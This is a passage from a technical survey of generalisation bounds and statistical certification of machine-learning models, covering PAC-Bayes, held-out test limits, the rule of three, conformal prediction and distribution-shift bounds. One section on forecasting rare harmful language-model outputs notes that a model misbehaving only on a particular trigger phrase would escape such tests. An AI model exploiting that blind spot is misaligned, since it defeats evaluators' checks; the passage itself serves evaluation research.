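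The least-norm interpolator depends only on the distinct inputs in the sample and the average label of each. One can match the two situations so that these inputs and averages, and therefore the fitted models, have the same distribution in both. A bound that is valid in the first situation must be large there, so it is also large in the second, where the model is good.

This leaves room for bounds that use more information. For instance, inspecting a sample from the finite list would reveal repeated inputs. An assumption about the distribution can also separate the two situations.

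Work on the *uniform convergence of interpolators* takes the second route by considering only models that fit their own sample exactly. This excludes the pairing of a good model with a flipped sample. For example, suppose each input has a few ordinary features x₁ and D independent normal noise features x₂ with total variance τ, where D is much larger than n. The models considered are then all linear rules (w₁, w₂) of length at most B that fit the sample exactly.

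The noise features of different examples are almost perpendicular, so their contributions w₂·x₂ have a mean square of at most about τB²/n on the sample. For an exact fit, these contributions must equal the errors left by the ordinary features. The mean squared training error of w₁ alone is therefore also at most about τB²/n. Ordinary uniform convergence carries this limit over to new data, because w₁ has few weights. On new inputs, the noise features add at most τB²/D, which is negligible. Hence, approximately,

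true squared error ≤ τB²/n

One way to interpolate the data is to use the true weights θ for the ordinary features and fit the label noise with the others. The least-norm interpolator's norm is no larger than this one's, so its square is at most about ‖θ‖² + nσ²/τ. Substituting this for B² gives a bound of σ² + τ‖θ‖²/n. If the second term is small, the bound is close to the best achievable error σ², so uniform convergence can explain benign overfitting after all.

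If the rule leaves some training error, the same argument gives

true squared error ≤ ( √(training error) + √(τB²/n) )²

This is an *optimistic rate*, a bound whose added term shrinks when the training error is low. Both versions assume that the noise features of new inputs are independent of those in the sample. They would be false for inputs from the finite list, so they don't conflict with Bartlett and Long's theorem. Anyone relying on the number would have to justify the independence assumption for their data.

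### When good and bad models cannot be told apart

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved a broader limit. If a class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, no formula that uses only the trained model, the sample and the class can be *uniformly tight*, meaning close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Any such estimate of the true error is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more in a large share of cases.

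Take d equally likely images that the model class can label in every possible way. Choose the true labelling at random and draw d/2 examples. Now compare two models that make no training errors. One is the true labelling, which some learning algorithm happened to favour in advance. The other fits the sample and guesses the labels of all remaining images, so its true error is about 25 per cent or more. Both are random labellings that agree with the sample, so nobody could tell them apart from the model and the sample alone. An estimate halfway between 0 and 25 per cent is off by 12.5 points for either model. An upper limit that covers the guesser must be at least 25 per cent for the perfect model as well.

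Knowing the learning algorithm can help in estimating its true error. For example, if the algorithm always returns the same function, the training error is an excellent estimate. But Gastpar and colleagues also proved that, for sufficiently rich classes, no algorithm can both learn certain problems well and have an error that anyone can estimate reliably from the sample.

Parity functions, which report whether the sum of a chosen subset of input bits is odd, illustrate this. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned one is either perfect or no better than guessing. With fewer examples than bits, several parity functions fit the sample. A learner that favours some of them succeeds if the true function is one of these and fails otherwise, and the sample may be compatible with both outcomes. For a version with 11 labels, any estimate of the error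 is off by about 45 percentage points in more than 40 per cent of cases. Choosing between the two possible errors by coin flip would be wrong half the time. Some neural networks can learn parity functions by gradient descent, so the result is relevant to at least some networks.

The same reasoning indicates which algorithms can have tight bounds. If we choose a distribution at random from a fixed collection and draw a sample from it, the best estimate of the true error, in the mean-square sense, is its average over the distributions that are still plausible given the sample, weighted by their probability. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of the true error among those distributions, so a tight bound is possible only if that variance is usually small. Algorithms whose output hardly changes when one example is left out can meet this condition, because the loss on the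 omitted example is then almost the same as a test on new data.

Gastpar and colleagues stress that their theorems don't show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network. They concede that it can be argued that uniform tightness is unimportant if people can check how tight a bound is in the case that concerns them. They recommend that researchers state, for every bound for overparameterised models (those flexible enough to fit the sample in many ways), the distributions or algorithms for which it is supposed to be tight. The theorems don't cover held-out data, because such data add information that is in neither the model nor the training sample.

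### Explaining, ranking and certifying

A complexity measure can also be useful without being a tight bound, because it may explain why a network generalises or rank networks by how well they do so. Dividing a valid bound by 1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged, but the result may no longer be a valid bound. If ten networks each had a bound of 30 per cent, the bounds would certify all ten but could not rank them.

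Two large studies tested how well complexity measures rank networks. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe the first, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues. It covered over 40 measures, mainly norms and measures of *flatness*, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change. The researchers varied common training settings and the width and depth of one type of convolutional network, then scored each measure by its average performance. Many measures that appear in generalisation bounds were negatively correlated with generalisation, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports, so someone choosing among networks by such a measure would tend to pick those that generalise worse.

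In a follow-up study, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to averaging because a good average hides failures. A measure can follow the error correctly under some changes and random seeds but fail badly under others. They therefore looked at worst-case performance and also varied the dataset's difficulty and the number of examples, which the first study had not done systematically.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested a PAC-Bayes bound based on the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a network with random weights would reproduce the training labels. In over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound was non-vacuous and followed changes in the data, the sample size and the architecture. It did not capture the effects of network width or optimiser choice. They call the results on its rigour and ease of computation promising but not fully conclusive.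 The bound may be good enough for choosing an architecture, but certifying a network requires a proof that covers the reported number.

### Wilson's case for the existing theory

Wilson argues that deep learning does not require a new theory of generalisation. He thinks it seems mysterious because people judge a model by everything it could fit, as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do, rather than by which of the possible solutions it prefers. He calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias*, as opposed to a hard restriction on the hypothesis class.

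Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the higher powers only if the data require them, but it can also fit pure noise exactly, as large networks can. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, fits CIFAR-10 images with partly altered labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably, though its performance declines steadily as more labels are altered. These behaviours are therefore not unique to neural networks.

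PAC-Bayes and the weighted union bound can express a preference for some solutions over others through the prior. Wilson argues that larger networks can have a stronger preference for compressible solutions, which would explain why adding parameters often helps. One proposed reason is that as networks grow, solutions that tolerate changes in the weights occupy a larger share of the space of possible weights. In support, he cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way.

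Zhang and colleagues hold the opposing view, which Wilson himself calls mainstream. In 2021 they repeated their claim that deep learning still requires rethinking generalisation. Wilson complains that they gave PAC-Bayes a single sentence in that paper. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter had objected more specifically that the numerically small bounds apply to compressed, randomised or otherwise modified networks and are hard to extend to the originals. Wilson answers that the weighted bound applies directly to ordinary networks with fixed weights, because a computer stores each weight with finite precision. He adds that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals.

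This answer establishes that the theory applies, but not that it gives a low error limit for a particular trained network. Wilson calls the bounds surprisingly tight and cites a limit of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. That figure requires a data-dependent prior. Without one, the limit from the same paper was about 58 per cent. The theory also assumes that the trained network is compressible. Wilson acknowledges that researchers are only beginning to understand how scale and other factors make training favour compressible solutions.

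The claim that recent bounds get tighter as models grow holds for some compression methods but not for others, such as the quantisation used for the token-level bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2.

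## Certifying a fixed model on held-out data

A team can avoid most of these difficulties by finishing the model first and then testing it on held-out data, labelled examples that played no part in training or choosing it. Because the network is fixed before the test, it counts as a single function, whatever its size or training. The complexity term ln M therefore disappears, leaving only Hoeffding's margin of 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples at δ = 0.05. Memorisation does not invalidate the bound either, because a network that had only memorised its training labels would do badly on the held-out examples. An aviation regulator accepts bounds computed this way.

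### The exact binomial limit

Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every kind of loss between 0 and 1. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the number of mistakes in n tests has a binomial distribution, and the team can use that distribution directly. After k mistakes, the *Clopper–Pearson limit* is the largest error rate p for which

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(n−i) ≥ δ, summing over i from 0 to k

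Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n answers are wrong. The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer mistakes at error rate p, so the limit excludes every rate at which this probability is below δ. The limit is below the true error rate only if k is so low that the true rate is excluded, which happens with probability at most δ.

With 250 mistakes in 10,000 tests, the exact binomial bound gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 2.8 per cent on the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.7 per cent. It is looser because it allows for as much random variation as a fair coin, and mistakes at a rate near 2.5 per cent vary much less. The kl form, known here as the Chernoff bound, requires kl(observed error ‖ true error) to be at most ln(1/δ)/n and gives 2.9 per cent. According to *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, no test-set bound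 for right-or-wrong losses improves on the exact binomial one.

Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for other bounded losses. The smoothed language-model loss has a range of about 18 bits, so testing on 10,000 fresh documents would give a bound 0.22 bits per token above the measured average, compared with 1.2 bits in the token-level bound for a model with 7 billion weights. The test would also cover new contexts.

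### When labels are scarce

The best training-set bounds are much weaker than these limits. Bazinet and colleagues certified networks with error rates of at most 3.45 per cent on MNIST and 28.13 per cent on CIFAR-10, at 99 per cent confidence. The exact limits for the same networks at the same confidence are 0.7 and 6.4 per cent, if we treat the two standard test sets of 10,000 images each as untouched.

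Holding out labels for testing does more harm when labels are scarce, because the model can't train on them, and retraining on them afterwards would void the certificate. If a team holds out 15 of its 30 labels and the model makes no mistakes on them, the upper limit on its error rate at δ = 0.05 is 18.1 per cent. A PAC-Bayes-kl bound could use all 30 labels for both training and certification. With no training errors, it gives 16.4 per cent if the posterior equals the prior, but stays below 18.1 per cent only while the divergence between them is under about 0.6. Even the CIFAR-10 posterior that hardly moved from its prior had a divergence of 1.62.

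Much of this penalty comes from the term ln(2√n) in the PAC-Bayes bound. Langford asked in 2002 whether the term could be removed, and the question is still open. Without it, the team could allow a divergence of up to 3.0. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* describes an experiment on artificial one-dimensional problems in which an optimiser tuned the prior, the learning method and the form of the bound. PAC-Bayes became competitive with the Chernoff test bound, but the exact binomial bound still gave better guarantees.

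### Rare failures and the rule of three

If a model makes no mistakes in n tests, the exact upper limit on its failure rate p is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which is very nearly ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 10,000 tests this is 0.03 per cent, about a fortieth of the limit from Hoeffding's inequality.

Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion therefore takes about three billion failure-free tests. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 billion. A model whose true failure rate is exactly one in a billion has a 5 per cent chance of passing three billion tests without a failure, and a model with a tenth of that rate still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once. Someone must also check the answers, which would take 95 years at one second each.

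Engineers encountered this problem long before neural networks were common. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or over a million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

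They also examined whether past debugging data could shorten the test. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions as bugs were fixed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs per second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed to certify a very low failure rate if classifiers failed independently. Two classifiers that each fail on one input in 32,000 would then fail together on about one in a billion, and each could be certified with about 96,000 failure-free tests. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. Independence is particularly doubtful for two networks trained on similar data, since the same inputs may be hard for both.

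Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend such strict requirements as reasonable. Even a limit of one critical failure per billion hours leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they doubt that anyone can show that complex software meets the limit. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6, while the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

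Repairing software can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Retraining a classifier after a failed test likewise resets the count of failure-free tests to zero.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Recent methods try to predict rare failures from far fewer tests. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a harmless response may still have, say, a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. It carries more information than a single pass or fail. Even if each of 100,000 queries has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harm, the chance of at least one harmful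 response is 63 per cent.

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and uses the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave. For one common family of distributions, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

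Of the misuse forecasts made from 900 queries, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries. In the main tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model, but a certificate at δ = 0.05 may be too low at most 5 per cent of the time. The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the ten highest scores already show how the tail behaves. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular phrase, and none of the 900 queries contains it, the scores will not reveal the problem.

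Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random input would make a small language model choose a particular next token. They knew the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per input distribution. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

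Wu and Hilton's most successful methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common. It then weights each occurrence of that output by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, so that the estimate is right on average. This requires knowing p(x). Wu and Hilton could compute it because they generated the inputs themselves, token by token, but nobody has a formula for the probability of a real user's query.

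An estimate that is accurate on average does not give an upper limit on the failure rate. If n draws from q produce no failures, the rule of three limits the failure rate under q to about 3/n. The rate under p may be up to B times the rate under q, where B is the largest value of p(x)/q(x). B is at least 1 because both distributions sum to 1, so importance sampling cannot certify a lower rate than ordinary testing without an assumption about where failures occur. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero.

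Wu and Hilton also tried a method that does not need to find a failure. It splits the network's last internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that produce the output of interest. This works if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee. Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give a probability of one in a billion. The accuracy of this approach depends on how well a fitted model of the activations describes the tail of their distribution.

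### Reusing a test set

A test set's guarantee holds only if the model does not depend on the test set. If a team fixes 1,000 models in advance and deploys the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the test set, the union bound applies again, with δ/1,000 for each model. If the selected model makes 250 mistakes in 10,000 tests, the exact upper limit on its error rate rises from 2.8 to 3.2 per cent.

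Hoeffding's term is much larger if each model depends on earlier scores. A score on 10,000 tests can take 10,001 values, so the second model could be any of 10,001 and the hundredth any of 10,001⁹⁹. With that many possible models, the term is 21 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 100 models fixed in advance. The team can avoid this increase by learning only whether each model passes a preset limit, and stopping at the first pass. A model is then tested only if all earlier ones failed, so there is only one possible model at each step and the term is the same as for 100 fixed models.

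Hoeffding's formula for a single model can badly understate the error when the test data were used to build the model. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess between two labels at random, and each is scored on the same 10,000 examples. If every classifier that scores below 50 per cent is reversed and all 1,000 then vote, each is right on about 50.4 per cent of the test examples, and the majority is right on about 60 per cent. The formula would put the error of the vote at no more than about 41 per cent, but on new inputs it is 50 per cent. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack of this kind in *The Ladder*, and propose a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

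Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed a more general defence in *The reusable holdout*. Their algorithm compares each model's error on the training data with its error on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training error, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise it reports the held-out error with random noise added. The guarantee weakens mainly when the two errors are far apart, so the same held-out data can be used to evaluate many more models than an ordinary test set.

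In practice, reusing test data seems to have done less damage than the theory allows. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores on reused and untouched test data in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Accuracy drops on newly collected versions of popular test sets, but the models that did best on the old versions generally do best on the new ones too. One likely reason is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so each additional model has less chance of a lucky score than an unrelated one would. These findings make a reused benchmark more credible as a guide to progress, but a team that wants the guarantee for its own model still needs examples it has never used.

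### Certifying a threshold or an abstention rule

Some models that cannot meet a required error rate when they give a single label for every input can meet it with *conformal prediction*, which lets a classifier return a set of labels. The team first scores how poorly the model's output fits the correct label on each of, say, 999 fresh examples. The score could be 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. For 90 per cent coverage, the team takes the 900th smallest score as a threshold. On a new input, the classifier returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

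If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds for any model and any shape of distribution.

The 90 per cent is an average over calibration samples as well as new inputs. About one calibration sample in twenty gives a classifier that covers less than 88.4 per cent of inputs. A team that wants a certificate for its own classifier can use the 916th smallest score, which ensures 90 per cent coverage with at least 95 per cent confidence. The prediction sets may still be too large to be useful, and coverage may be poor for particular kinds of input.

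*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of guarantee to other losses and decision rules. Suppose a classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and passes other inputs to a person. The team wants an error rate of at most 1 per cent among the classifier's answers. Before seeing the calibration data, it lists possible thresholds, starting with the most cautious. It then computes an exact 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate at each threshold. With 10,000 calibration examples, the results might be as follows.

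| Confidence threshold | Answers | Mistakes | Observed error, % | Limit on error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 7,000 | 45 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 8,000 | 70 | 0.88 | 1.07 |

The team works down the list and stops at the first limit above 1 per cent, so it can deploy the threshold of 0.95. It needs no union bound over the thresholds, because it can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens with a probability of at most 5 per cent. If the team wanted to choose freely among 100 listed thresholds, each would get a failure probability of δ/100, and the limit at 0.95 would be 1.02 per cent, just too high.

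### Verifying regions around test points

Testing checks a network at individual points, while formal verification can prove that the network gives the same label throughout a small neighbourhood of a point. The two are easy to combine when the property of interest is robustness. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* uses independent examples and a local robustness check to give high-probability guarantees for new inputs, with a sample size that does not depend on the number of input dimensions or classes. In the simplest case, if a verifier confirms robustness at 9,750 of 10,000 fresh inputs, the same binomial calculation as before limits the share of inputs where it would fail to confirm robustness to about 2.8 per cent.

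Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, propose tightening the limit on ordinary error by using a verified region, identified independently of the test set, where the network makes no mistakes. If an input falls in this region with probability v, their closed formula divides Hoeffding's term by about √(1 + v) for large samples. A second version, which has to be solved numerically, should reduce the term further. With 100 tests, 5 mistakes and v = 0.21, the second version would halve the term from 12.2 to 6.1 percentage points, giving a limit of 11.1 per cent. The exact binomial limit, which needs no verification, is lower, at 10.2 per cent.

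The closed formula also appears to be invalid for small δ. For example, a model that is right everywhere in a verified region containing half of all inputs, and wrong everywhere else, has a true error of 50 per cent. With 10,000 tests and δ at one in a million, the formula adds 2.15 points to the observed error. But the probability that the observed error is more than 2.15 points below 50 per cent is about nine in a million, which exceeds δ. The proof seems not to account for variation between samples in the number of test points inside the region. Verification does not change the distribution of the number of mistakes, so it cannot by itself make the count more informative.

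Verification can still save labels. Inputs in the verified region need no further checking, so the team can use all n labels on inputs outside it. If it finds no mistakes there, the rule of three limits the overall error to about 3(1 − v)/n. The value of v must come from data, and Walker and Lomuscio show how to replace it with a Clopper–Pearson lower limit from a separate sample, which adds a second failure probability. The team must also be sure that the correct label stays the same throughout each neighbourhood, since the verifier only proves that the network's label does.

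Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion with a million labels would require the verified region to contain about 99.97 per cent of all inputs. Small neighbourhoods around individual photographs are unlikely to cover nearly that much, because few new photographs are almost identical to an old one. Walker and Lomuscio leave the practical use of their approach to future work.

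## What bounds say when the data distribution changes

A held-out test certifies a classifier only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test data. Suppose a classifier has a true error of 2.8 per cent and gets every member of one group wrong, and the group makes up 1 per cent of that distribution. If the group grows to 30 per cent of deployment inputs and the classifier still errs on about 1.8 per cent of the others, its error rises to about 31 per cent, with 30 points from the group and 1.3 from the other inputs. A certificate of 2.8 per cent remains correct for the old distribution but does not cover the new one.

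A guarantee for deployment needs a limit on how much the data distribution can change. The available theorems differ in what they limit and in whether a team can check that the limit holds.

### Density ratios

The density ratio w(x) is how many times more likely an input is in deployment than in the sampled distribution. In the example it is 30 for members of the group and about 0.7 for everyone else. Suppose that it never exceeds C and that the labels depend on the inputs in the same way as before, an assumption called *covariate shift*. Every kind of mistake is then at most C times as common in deployment, so

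deployment error ≤ C × sampled error

With C = 30, the limit is 84 per cent. A team that knows only C cannot tighten this limit, because all of the mistakes might fall on inputs that become 30 times as common.

The largest ratio lets a single rare kind of input determine the whole bound. A milder measure is M₂, the average of w(x)² over the sampled distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

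deployment error ≤ √( M₂ × sampled error )

M₂ is about 9.5 in the example, which lowers the limit to 52 per cent.

### Importance weighting

If the team knows the ratio w(x) for each input, it can estimate the deployment error from the old sample by weighting each mistake by w(x), as in the importance sampling used for rare outputs. This requires covariate shift and *overlap*, meaning that every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in the sample.

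*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) names uncontrolled variance as this method's main drawback, since a few examples with large weights can dominate the result. A lemma in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) bounds the variance by M₂/n for losses between 0 and 1. With 10,000 examples, the weighted estimate in the example has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.16 points for the ordinary error estimate. A direct test on about 240 labelled deployment inputs would be just as precise as the weighted estimate.

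Hoeffding's inequality handles these weights badly because a single weighted mistake can count as 30, and its margin grows from 1.2 to 37 points. Since weighted losses are never negative, an inequality based on their second moment does better. For one fixed classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

deployment error ≤ weighted error on the sample + √( 2 M₂ ln(1/δ) / n )

This adds 7.5 points in the example. In 2010, Corinna Cortes, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri extended the analysis to learned classifiers. They measured the shift with Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln M₂.

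M₂ can be very large even when the shift is hard to see. If the means of 1,000 independent normal features each move by a tenth of a standard deviation, M₂ is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A margin of 10 points at δ = 0.05 then requires about 13 million labelled examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 labelled inputs from deployment would give the same margin.

The team also rarely knows the ratios. It can estimate them by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but the bound doesn't account for errors in those estimates. If the shift only changes the shares of known groups, the team can instead test each group separately. In the example, a sample of 10,000 would typically contain 100 members of the group, all misclassified, and 180 mistakes among the other 9,900 inputs. Weighting an exact limit on each group's error rate by the group's share of deployment inputs gives an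 overall limit of about 31.4 per cent. This works only if someone has identified the group and knows how common it will be in deployment.

### The domain-adaptation bound

In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, a team has labelled examples from the old distribution and only unlabelled inputs from the new one. The standard bound, which goes back to work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 2007, compares the deployed classifier h with a reference classifier f. This f is the member of a chosen class whose errors on the two distributions have the lowest sum, λ, known as the *joint error*. The proof takes three steps:

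1. As with a trained network and its compressed substitute, the deployment error of h is at most that of f plus their rate of disagreement in deployment.
2. Disagreement in deployment exceeds disagreement on the old distribution by at most the *discrepancy*, which is the largest such excess for any member of the class.
3. If h and f disagree on an old input, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

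Adding these up gives

deployment error ≤ sampled error + discrepancy + λ

The 2007 version instead measures the shift by how much the probability of any set the class can pick out changes between the distributions. It also adds a VC term to account for estimating a learned classifier's error from a sample.

The discrepancy depends only on inputs, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. But estimating it requires finding the worst member of the class, and Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) report in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that all known algorithms for this take exponential time, even for halfspaces, the linear rules with a threshold.

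The joint error is harder to handle because it involves the deployment labels. Suppose a group makes up 30 per cent of deployment and never appears in the sample. Consider two possible labellings that give opposite labels to every member of the group and agree everywhere else. The labelled sample and the unlabelled deployment inputs are the same under both. Whatever h predicts for the group, its errors there under the two labellings add up to 30 percentage points, so its error is at least 15 per cent under one of them. Any limit on its error that is valid for both labellings must therefore be at least 15 per cent.

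Choosing a different class does not avoid this. If the class contains both labellings, λ can be zero under either one, but the discrepancy is at least 15 points. If it contains only one, the discrepancy may be small, but λ may be as high as 30 points under the other labelling, and the data would not reveal it. Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál published impossibility theorems for domain adaptation in 2010. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, cites them as showing that λ is unavoidable in the worst case.

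Stavropoulos also warns against the popular practice of reweighting the old sample until the discrepancy is small. The reweighting may increase λ by any amount without the learner detecting it, so the bound as a whole may get worse.

He shows instead that the sampled-error term can be removed. He looks for a classifier h whose disagreement with each f in the class, measured on deployment inputs, is at most f's error on the labelled distribution plus a small ε. Because this holds when f is the reference classifier, the deployment error of h is at most λ + ε. Checking the condition doesn't require labels for the deployment inputs. If h meets the condition with disagreement measured on the labelled distribution instead, its deployment error is at most λ + discrepancy + ε.

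The gain is clearest when there is no shift. If the best classifier in the class errs on 5 per cent of inputs, λ is 10 per cent. The usual bound on that classifier's error is then 15 per cent, and the new bound is 10 per cent plus ε. A large held-out test would give a limit only slightly above 5 per cent.

### Values for neural networks

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) surveyed 25 bounds of this kind. None of the original papers had computed its complete bound. Even under the assumptions of covariate shift and overlap, only three bounds had no terms that required deployment labels.

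Four PAC-Bayes bounds were computed on two tasks. In the first, networks separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in a mixture of MNIST images and versions with photographic backgrounds, and the proportions of the two kinds of image changed between the sample and deployment. The second used chest X-rays from two collections, with 246,072 images in the source data and 89,696 in the target. The density ratio reached about 11 in both tasks. Without data-dependent priors, all four bounds exceeded 100 per cent.

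One of their bounds shows why:

deployment error ≤ (1/γ) × weighted training error + C (KL + ln(1/δ)) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)n )

Here KL is the divergence between posterior and prior, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team fixes in advance. The largest density ratio, C, multiplies the whole complexity term. Dziugaite and Roy's two-class MNIST network had a divergence of about 5,100 on 55,000 images. At γ = 1/2, this makes the complexity term about 19 percentage points without shift, and it would be 204 points with C = 11.

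Fitting the prior to part of the data made the divergence small and brought some of the bounds below the error of random guessing. The lowest bound included a term that Breitholtz and Johansson calculated from deployment labels, so a team without such labels could not use it. The importance-weighted bound above was nearly as low and needs no deployment labels.

These conditions were favourable because both tasks satisfied covariate shift and overlap by construction, and the calculations treated the density ratios as known exactly. Covariate shift cannot be verified statistically without deployment labels, and Breitholtz and Johansson note that common benchmarks violate overlap. In one benchmark, a network trained on photographs of house numbers is tested on handwritten digits, and hardly any image could belong to both collections.

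### Searching for a plausible way to be wrong

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, fix the classifier h and train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with h on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. This replaces the search over a whole class with a search for one critic. If the critic can do both, some labelling fits the old data about as well as h does and makes h wrong in deployment.

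Their bound is

deployment error ≤ sampled error + (new disagreement − old disagreement) + √( (n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm) )

where n and m are the numbers of old and new inputs. With 10,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points. With only 68 new inputs, as in some of their benchmarks, it is about 19.

The bound also assumes that the true labelling does not increase disagreement more than the critic does. In the opening example, the true increase is 28.5 points. A critic that recognises the group and reverses h's answers on it produces an increase of 29 points, so the bound holds. If the critic's features do not distinguish the group from other inputs, the critic may find no such increase, and the bound could be far too low.

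Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets and compared it with methods that estimate the error from the classifier's confidence. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual error, and how often the actual error was no higher than predicted. The last column is for *domain-adversarial* training, which penalises features that reveal whether an input comes from the old or new data.

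| Method | Average distance, points | Held with other training, % | Held with domain-adversarial training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30.0 | 18.3 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Critic using only the class scores | 15.0 | 98.9 | 75.0 |

The distances are for training methods that are not domain-adversarial. The confidence methods come closer to the actual error on average, but they underestimate it for most shifts, and by more when it is larger. The critic can fail with domain-adversarial training because this training suppresses ways of telling old inputs from new ones, and a critic that disagrees with h much more on new inputs than on old ones would be one. The critic then finds little disagreement even if h is often wrong.

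The bound's 98.9 per cent success rate on benchmarks does not make it a certificate at δ = 0.01. The theorem's δ covers only the random choice of inputs, and the benchmark shifts are not a random sample of the shifts that will affect future classifiers. Rosenfeld and Garg call the result "almost" provable because, as they acknowledge, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling terms. They defend the assumption by arguing that nobody chooses the true labelling to make a particular classifier fail.

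### Certificates over a ball of distributions

Another approach is to state in advance how far the distribution may move and certify the worst case within that distance. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the *Hellinger distance* H, defined for probabilities p and q by

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(x) q(x))

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no inputs in common. The square roots of the probabilities in any distribution form a vector of length 1, so one can treat a shift as a rotation. If φ is the angle between the old and new vectors, cos φ = 1 − H². Write the sampled error as sin²θ. The formula that Weber and colleagues derive for the error rate is then equivalent to

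deployment error ≤ sin²(θ + φ)

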